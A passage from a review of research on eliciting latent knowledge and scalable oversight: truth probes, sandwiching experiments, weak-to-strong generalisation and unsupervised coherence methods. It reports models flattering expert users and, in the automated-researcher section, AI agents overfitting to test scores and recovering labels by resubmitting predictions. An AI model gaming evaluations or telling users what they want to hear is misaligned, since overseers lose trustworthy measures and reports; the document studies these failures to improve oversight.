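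A truth probe might only learn which words tend to appear in true statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this for probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. The probes were trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested on Spanish words and their English translations. They scored 0.97 on both a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, so the wording doesn't explain the probes' scores.

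A much smaller change between training and test questions gave a worse result. When the probes learned only from "larger than" statements and were tested on "smaller than" statements, the larger model's probe scored 0.55 and the smaller model's scored 0.07, which means its answers were almost exactly reversed. So a probe may fail on questions closely related to its training questions even if a similar probe succeeds on questions that look unrelated. Including opposites in the training set helps.

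Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, got better results when moving probes from easy material to hard. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Probes also generalised better in more capable models, which is encouraging if the trend continues.

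But exam questions often require recall more than calculation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) increased the number of steps needed to judge a statement while keeping its subject the same. The easiest statements said that a city is in a country. Harder ones said, for example, that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Both kinds draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, but the harder ones also require counting.

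Probes trained on the simple statements still worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but their performance fell towards chance on counting. Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained directly on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer that the transferred probe didn't detect.

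The pattern was similar for arithmetic, where a probe trained on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three. But even probes trained on three operations did poorly, so the model may not have computed the answer by the end of the statement. That possibility matters for hard questions, many of which would take long chains of reasoning, because a probe that reads a single token after the question can't find a conclusion the network hasn't reached yet.

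Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model whether the statement was correct changed the directions the probes learned and often improved transfer between arithmetic and simple facts. This is modest evidence for Burns's suggestion that a prompt might lead a model to consider whether a sentence is true. Asking the question didn't fix the probes' poor results on the harder tasks. Difficulty may not be the only cause of those results, because the models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters and longer lists also make longer sentences.

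In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect truth in Llama-3.3-70B's activations on five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others.

Probes trained on the other kinds of truth failed when the model was flattering a user, scoring an AUROC of about 0.55, barely above chance. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own.

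Nobody planted these errors, and they involve a model repeating what a person believes, so they are closer to the problem of human simulation than anything Bob does. This makes the failure serious, but there is some doubt about what it means. Changing your mind can be reasonable when someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with your answer. In some of these cases, the model may have come to favour the user's answer, and a probe that classified that answer as true would be correctly detecting the model's view.

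A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including flattery. Ying and colleagues conclude that the network has both general and subject-specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on a single subject picks up a mixture of the two. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that there is no general direction. But researchers needed labelled examples of flattery to find a direction that worked on flattery, and nobody can label the corresponding examples for questions beyond human competence.

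They also compared chat models with the same models before their later training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on flattery before that training and 0.62 after it. Training for human approval may therefore make this kind of imitation harder to detect, and fitting probes on an earlier version of the model, where available, might work better. Pushing the activations along a subject-specific direction made the model favour correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The model may encode general truth without using it much to choose its answers.

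Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, finding that the directions for seven tasks were mostly unrelated and transferred well only among similar tasks, such as trivia questions. Training on mixtures of tasks didn't fix this. The disagreement is probably partly due to Azizian and colleagues predicting whether the model's own answer was correct, while Ying and colleagues mostly classified statements written by someone else. A network could have a general way to represent that a statement is false but no general way to represent that it has just made a mistake.

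### When a probe does better than the model

When a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, there is often a more ordinary explanation than the model knowing something it isn't saying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributes such gaps mainly to calibration. The probe has learned from many examples of the task, while the model answers without any and may lean too far towards one of the options.

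*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested newer models on judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was right 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing, while a probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time. Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the model's output probabilities, since its accuracy rose to 81.0% when the researchers adjusted the threshold at which its output counted as one answer or the other. With the same adjustment, the two larger models reached 92.7% and 94.2%.

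The wording of the conclusions also accounted for much of the probe's performance. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when they were included. A comparison like this is needed before attributing the full score to the model's knowledge. Anyone claiming to have found latent knowledge should also run the output adjustment, which takes little effort.

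### Confidence when nobody knows

None of these experiments carries out the confidence test, but a few studies measure parts of it.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on statements that the model can't know to be true or false. They mixed statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a place called Marbate, with true and false statements about real ones. Across 16 models, the usual probes confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. This casts doubt on the confidence test. Canavan and colleagues found a similar problem when they mixed political claims with mathematics.

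Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that an undecided score, such as 0.5, is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't read what the model represents. Their alternative learns a third category, "neither", from labelled examples. Like questions with no fact of the matter, invented statements could serve as a control for the confidence test.

Questions about the future come closer to what Burns had in mind, since people couldn't look up the answers when the questions were written. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe that estimates whether an 8-billion-parameter model's forecast will turn out to be right. The probe was better calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words, with an average gap between confidence and actual success rate of 0.044, compared with 0.093. But it was no better at telling right forecasts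 from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for the model's stated confidence.

That scale may not carry over to other subjects. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained probes on factual questions, where they were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probes still ranked answers usefully, but their probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were right. A test that compares average confidence depends on those probabilities. The probes also failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently, which a misconception learned from human text could easily produce.

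## Experiments with supervisors who know less than the model

Nobody can mark answers to questions beyond human competence, so researchers use questions that are too hard for a particular supervisor, either a layperson or a small, weak AI model. The supervised model knows more than the supervisor, and the researchers withhold an answer key until the end. As with the chemistry questions put to a layperson, a right answer may only show that the model has learned what experts say.

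### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, proposed *sandwiching* experiments, in which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, people who barely know French would try to get good translations from a model, and fluent speakers would then judge the results. The non-experts may question or train the model however they like, but they can't use any help from the experts, including anything they have written. If the non-experts do as well as the experts could have done with the same model, their method might also work when there are no experts.

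In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Their participants could only chat with a fixed 52-billion-parameter assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and limited participants to five minutes per question, so that they lacked time instead of expertise.

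Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group because these two beat the model without help, scoring 84% and 89%.

| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | Timed QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
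| Four assisted people, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. They said it helped to restart the conversation and ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, a manual coherence check that exposed contradictions.

The participants' confidence was less reliable than their answers. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for questions beyond human competence. This probably taught them little, because accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

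Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias*, the most informative follow-up, with less encouraging results. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Some of the gain may therefore come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

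Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. Using the simple strategy, the two would score 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76% together, without the person judging whether the model was right. The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person does. It also explains the MMLU result better than the QuALITY one, where participants could check the model's claims against the story.

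Recchia and colleagues then chose questions whose answers people were unlikely to know. In their first study, 192 participants answered two-choice questions about medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. Participants scored 55% alone, little better than guessing, and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by always accepting its direct answer.

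Reading the model's arguments for both options beforehand made no significant difference overall, but it helped participants when the model was wrong. The researchers also examined 72 conversations that ended with the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model had given the right answer in the conversation. Looking for contradictions would not help with a model that had learned a popular misconception and repeated it consistently.

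The second study gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by the model whose answer they were checking. The group with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for the group without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to open-ended work by having users without software expertise guide a model as it writes product requirements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker judge gives better feedback after hearing a debate than after hearing a single adviser. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but oversight succeeded less often in all four as the supervised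 system grew stronger.

All of these methods depend on the answers the model gives. They test whether people can use those answers well, and would give the same result whether the answers reflected the model's own conclusions or repeated an expert's.

### Replacing the non-expert with a small model

Human participants are slow and expensive. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced them with small language models. The work came from OpenAI, where Collin Burns was then one of the lead researchers. The method has four steps:

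1. Train a small model on correct answers to half of the questions. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher answer the other half, mistakes included.
3. Train a much larger model on the teacher's answers. This is the student.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

If the student only learned to imitate the teacher, it would score the same as the teacher. The hope is that the larger model already understands the task from pre-training, so that even flawed labels are enough to show it what to do. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the name for what happens when the student does better than its teacher. The researchers measured it by the *performance gap recovered*:

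performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the measure is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the bad labels did not lower the student's score. The measure is unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. With a teacher at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one extra percentage point for the student raises the result by 0.5.

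The models, all from the GPT-4 family, ranged from roughly GPT-2's level to GPT-4 itself. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
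| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Preferred ChatGPT replies | About 10%, and rarely above 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but no method worked well on every task. The poor result on predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer matters most in practice, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

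### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

The largest improvement came from the *auxiliary confidence loss*, which lets the student disagree with its teacher. Let p be the student's probability for Yes and w the teacher's. Let h be the student's current answer rounded to 1 or 0. The loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE(p, w) + α × CE(p, h)

CE is *cross-entropy*, a standard penalty for differing from a target. For a target q,

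CE(p, q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. The first part of L therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's answer, and the second pulls it towards a more confident version of its own. The weight α decides how much each part counts. It starts at 0, so that the student first learns the task from the teacher, and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

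The two parts together are equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α)w + αh. Here are some invented cases with α = 0.75:

| Teacher's probability of Yes | Student's probability of Yes | Student's rounded answer | Target for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.775 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.125 |

In the first case, the student's disagreement is well founded, and the loss lets the student keep its answer. Plain training would have used a target of 0.30.

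The table uses a threshold of 0.5, but Burns and colleagues moved the threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch counted as Yes. This adjustment, like CCS, suits a balanced set of questions.

The loss made students copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes. It helped most when the student was much larger than the teacher, and it slightly hurt small students. A simpler loss that pushes p away from 0.5 usually worked less well.

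Like the confidence loss in CCS, this loss creates confidence, whereas the confidence test is meant to measure confidence that a model already has. In the last two rows of the table, a student that leans very slightly towards Yes gets a target of 0.875, and one that leans very slightly towards No gets 0.125. Matching these targets would raise either student's confidence, measured as |2p − 1|, from 0.10 to 0.75 without any new information about the question.

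The loss improved accuracy on language questions because the large models' own leanings were mostly right. If a model's leaning came from a misconception in human text, the same loss would strengthen the misconception. Researchers would have to apply the confidence test before any training of this kind.

### When students copy their teachers' mistakes

With plain training, a student's rate of agreement with its teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. Suppose a teacher is right 70% of the time and its student gives the same answer 80% of the time. Even if the student matches every correct answer, it must also repeat a third of the teacher's mistakes.

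The student tended to start copying the teacher during training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying that moment requires correct answers. With the confidence loss, stopping at the best moment would have recovered only about 5 more points.

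Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that language models have difficulty reproducing the errors of smaller models.

The researchers tested this by changing the kind of mistake in the labels. In one experiment, the teacher was a probe that used only some of the student's activations, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student did hardly any better than the teacher. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the teacher's. Students trained on these did much better than their labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn. In Friedl and colleagues' theoretical work, too, an evaluator's predictable mistakes are the ones that reward dishonesty.

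The most extreme version made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is the paper's most direct evidence about the human simulator. A model that can easily predict its supervisor's answer learns to give that answer, and rewarding confidence does little to stop it. However, reading the verdict in the prompt is easier for the model than having to predict it.

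Even so, a student's activations may contain better information than its answers. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate when applied to the original large model. After the model had been trained on the teacher's flawed labels, a new probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Training on correct labels throughout gave 82%. So flawed supervision can make correct answers easier to extract from a model's activations even when the model doesn't output them, though training the probe still required correct answers.

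The paper gives two warnings about its results. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's errors. Second, the pre-training data may already have contained the answers. Simple science questions like those in the experiment are common on the internet, and the chess data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in the training text, so it could be harder to draw out.

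An experiment with images partly addresses the second warning. The students were vision models trained on images without labels, and the teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier. The teacher scored 56.6%, the better student 64.2% and that student's ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Weak supervision can therefore draw out something a model has never seen stated. However, people invented the categories and can easily check them, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts that people lack.

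### Why students improve, and how far the gains carry over

Later work offers several explanations for why students do better than their teachers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theory in which the gain appears when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and is larger when the two models are more mismatched. This is consistent with the experiment that had the verdict in the prompt, where the student could fit the mistakes and the gain almost vanished.

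According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other theories of weak-to-strong generalization rely on the student having more capacity, on restrictions that keep the student simple, or on stopping its training early. The paper also analyses a simple case with none of these, in which teacher and student fit the same kind of linear model and the student trains until it stops improving. The explanation matters because some gains could disappear with more data or longer training, while a gain from knowledge already in the model should be more likely to last.

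A student can also improve because its teacher knows things it doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that this is how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%, since the teacher has been trained on correct answers for the task and so knows different things from the student. The experiments used 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, with the confidence loss. If this is right, the performance gap recovered reflects both what the student learns from the teacher and what it already knew, and only the second is evidence of latent knowledge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise stresses finding out whether the strong model already knows an answer before relying on the weak label.

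The highest scores so far come from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with half a billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot replies people preferred, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

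One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, combines CCS with a reward for confidence. It finds a CCS probe in the student and gives more weight to training examples where the probe and the teacher agree. It then adjusts the student to increase

consistency × |2p − 1|

averaged over unlabelled examples. Consistency here means giving the same verdict when the two replies swap places. The second factor is the same measure of confidence as in the confidence test, but used as a training target. The method shows that the ideas behind CCS can be very useful when combined with a weak teacher. It doesn't show that confidence identifies the truth on hard questions, since the teacher's labels also helped to choose which end of the probe meant "better".

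These scores should be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the results, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test questions. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out the correct labels of individual questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried a different method, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the range of chance.

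### Telling the model who is judging

Most of these methods try to limit the damage from bad feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method of the same name that instead gives the model information about how good the feedback is. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, for example how biased or easily persuaded they are, and the model learns to give answers that this evaluator would reward. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training, in the hope that the model will give answers that the ideal evaluator would reward.

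The researchers present this as a possible way to elicit latent knowledge. When feedback doesn't identify the evaluator, the model has to learn a single way of answering that satisfies every possible evaluator. If the feedback is labelled, the model can learn that the errors come from the evaluator, so it has less incentive to make them everywhere.

One experiment tried the method on a simple case of flattery. The model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned s points, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage. In the final test, this percentage was 0%.

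| Training | Accuracy in the final test |
|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 73.8% |

Individual runs varied widely around the average. In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to respond to the descriptions, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

The test was also easier than it sounds. Half the evaluators in training had s below 1, which means that rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it. The model therefore had plenty of direct practice at being honest with strict evaluators, and the test evaluator was only slightly stricter. Without the descriptions, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earned the same on average, which helps explain why the other models did no better than guessing.

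In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted writing, labelled with one of four slants, and then asked for writing with an "unbiased" label, which it had not seen in training. It treated opposing views even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, but it refused more often. The labels undid part of the harm from the biased data but brought out nothing that the original model wasn't already doing.

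The researchers raise the objection that a model might ignore a description of an evaluator who couldn't exist and respond to the kind of evaluator it has encountered. Questions beyond human competence make this problem worse. The model might take "an ideal evaluator" to mean a very careful human expert and give the answer that expert would approve. It would then be an improved human simulator, like the imagined reporter that copies an overseer more careful than any in its training data. One-digit sums can't show whether a model is doing this, because a careful human would get them all right.

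### Teachers who don't know

Burns's original proposal is about people who don't know the answer, but most weak-to-strong experiments measure what students do when the teacher is wrong.

How a teacher expresses uncertainty greatly affects what the student learns. On the language questions, the labels were the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.5, plain training rewards the student for giving 0.5 too, even if the student knows the answer. If the teacher had to pick an answer instead, it would guess, and its mistakes would be closer to the random errors that students handled well. But in the experiments with random errors, the labels were still right more often than wrong. If every label on the hard questions were a coin toss, the labels would contain no information about the answers, and the student would have to rely on what it had learned from easier questions.

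*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that no single specialist can solve, and finds that feedback from narrowly specialised doctors or financial analysts can still be enough to evaluate a model accurately. This works because each specialist knows something relevant, but on a very hard question perhaps nobody does.

The participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues were close to ideal uncertain supervisors, answering 55% of two-choice questions correctly. The study measured how well they did with the model's help, and they mostly moved towards its answer. It didn't examine whether the model represented their uncertainty separately from its own view.

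The weak-to-strong data could come closer. Burns and colleagues found that their teachers' probabilities were usually well calibrated, so a probability near 0.5 was a fair sign that the teacher didn't know the answer. Researchers could check whether a student never rewarded for confidence was both confident and right on the questions where its teacher's probability was near 0.5. The paper's analysis of copying separates questions only by whether the teacher was right or wrong.

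A positive result would show that the student hadn't simply copied its teacher, but the student could still be a human simulator, because most questions that are hard for a small language model are easy for people.

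## Experiments without labels, including questions with no answer

A weak teacher's labels contain some information about the right answers, but people can't supply even weak labels for a question that nobody can settle. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out a model's knowledge without any correct labels. CCS does this with activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), which mostly works with the model's own predictions and has given much better results.

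### Labels that predict one another

ICM takes a collection of unlabelled claims and searches for True and False labels that fit together. To measure the fit, it hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden one. Repeating this for every claim gives the *mutual predictability* of the set:

mutual predictability = sum over all claims of log P(this label | all the other labelled claims)

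ICM also counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled True. The full score is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty (1), honesty is more harmless than lying (2), cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code (3), and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests (4). The probabilities below are invented.

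| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −45 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The third row scores badly because its labels follow no single idea. The second row reverses every label in the first and is nearly as coherent, so ICM depends on the model giving the ordinary meaning of "harmless" a higher probability than its opposite. The last row gets the best score even though its labels contradict each other. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.) Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

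Four claims have only 16 possible sets of labels, but a thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so ICM looks for a good set without trying them all:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an old one, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the best.
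4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search keeps about 90% of changes that lower the score by one point when T is 10, but only 37% when T is 1. Keeping some of these changes helps it recover from early mistakes. Afterwards, the researchers train the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

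Mutual predictability is highest when the model gives every hidden label a probability near 1, so ICM, like CCS, rewards confidence. ICM's labels therefore can't be used as independent evidence in the confidence test.

### Near the accuracy of correct labels

Wen and colleagues tried ICM on three tasks, using Llama 3.1 models that had only been pre-trained. In GSM8K, the model judges proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, and in Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The third task, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

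| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

On Alpaca, the "right" answer was the majority vote of four people, so ICM's advantage there means it predicted a group's opinion better than single annotators' labels did. The researchers also randomly moved the errors in ICM's labels while keeping the accuracy the same. Models did worse with these labels, probably because ICM's original mistakes fitted the model's own understanding of the task.

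Wen and colleagues also applied the method at a larger scale, labeling 5,000 pairs of replies and using the labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model gave the scores, so they don't show directly whether the assistant's answers were truer.

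Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that the correct answers had leaked into the rule about contradictions. The leak affects the TruthfulQA result, which would matter most here because it seems to show a model preferring the truth to a popular mistake. For TruthfulQA, the rule forced two responses to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels were the same. Suppose one response wrongly names London as the biggest European city without a national government, and another wrongly names Rome. Under the rule, the search must label both true or both false. Since the responses contradict each other, "both false" is an easy choice, and the model needs to recognise only one of them as wrong to label both correctly.

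### Guessing who wrote a blog post

One task comes closer to a question beyond human competence. Each item has two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task is to say which is more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so an answer key existed. Wen and colleagues recruited five people with extensive reading and writing experience. Their estimated accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model reached about 80% with either ICM's labels or the correct ones.

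A model that copied a typical reader's judgement would score about 60%, so ICM must have found something else. This is good evidence that a method without labels can bring out knowledge that ordinary readers lack. It is weaker evidence that the method can choose that knowledge over human opinion, because people rarely write down their guesses about the gender of anonymous bloggers, so the network may have had few such opinions to imitate.

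There may also have been little knowledge left to bring out. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the untrained model got about 75% with an ordinary prompt and about 78% with correctly labelled examples. The ordinary prompt got roughly 65% in the original experiment, and Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the prompt's format explains part of the difference. Wen and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model was confident on the pairs that divided the human readers.

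### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed another task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The model had to choose the better poem with no hint of this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The model could presumably detect which poems contained the word "sun", but it had no indication that the word mattered. ICM can only find a distinction that is already *salient*, meaning prominent in how the model understands the task. This is a problem for hard questions, because the truth about something no person understands may be much less salient than some familiar idea. Without an answer key, researchers might not notice that ICM had found the wrong distinction.

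### How much of the gain needs ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to know which parts of ICM mattered, and found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. One was to put examples with random labels in the prompt, which show the model what kind of task it has even though the labels carry no information. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between an ordinary prompt and a prompt full of correctly labelled examples. Another was *bootstrapping*, in which the model labels some examples and the researchers put those labels in the prompt for the next round. Bootstrapping while removing contradictions recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

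They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would require correct answers to check the labels against.

The simple methods also no longer matched correct labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 items to about 30,000. Correct labels then added roughly ten percentage points, while the model's own labels usually added nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that training on many correct labels teaches the model new things, while the smaller experiments mostly bring out what it already knows. They see no strong reason to expect these techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge, because the techniques may fail where a human belief is prominent, consistent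 and wrong.

### Coherent opinions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one after another. A more probable set also has a shorter description. For example, a set with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to specify, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. (ICM's score is slightly different because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones.)

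The researchers consider methods that combine some correct labels with a preference for short descriptions. They prove that these methods have the best worst-case accuracy guarantee when description length is measured using the probabilities closest to the process that generated the right answers. A pre-trained model is usually the best available approximation to that process, so the labels that seem to be missing are, in a sense, already in the pre-training data.

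For questions people can answer, this is reassuring. But where a model assigns a higher probability to a widely shared mistake than to the truth, the most coherent set of labels will include the mistake.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, show that coherence can pick out opinion. They used ICM to infer how people in a particular country, or supporters of an American political party, would answer survey questions. They then put the inferred answers in a chat model's prompt and had the model predict the group's answers to other questions. The model was right 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for parties, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the prompt contained the groups' real answers.

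The method that recovers correct mathematics also recovers the views of Democrats or Republicans, depending on the prompt. Labels that predict one another can come from any consistent point of view. This supports the earlier objection that a coherence check may not separate a model's own view from what it believes people think.

Mahbub and colleagues also used mutual predictability to measure confidence, though only confidence about what a group believes. They asked people for the answers that were hardest for the model to predict from the group's other answers, and this helped more than asking arbitrary questions.

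ICM also has no "undecided" label, so it gives a definite answer even to a question of values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels matched the reference answers at least 81% of the time on all four models. Those answers came from crowdworkers, so a high score shows that ICM reproduced human opinion.

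### Training on easy questions

*Easy-to-hard generalisation* uses correct labels, but only for questions that people can answer reliably. The hope is that a model trained on these will also give right answers to harder questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well this works with

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) ÷ (hard − untrained)

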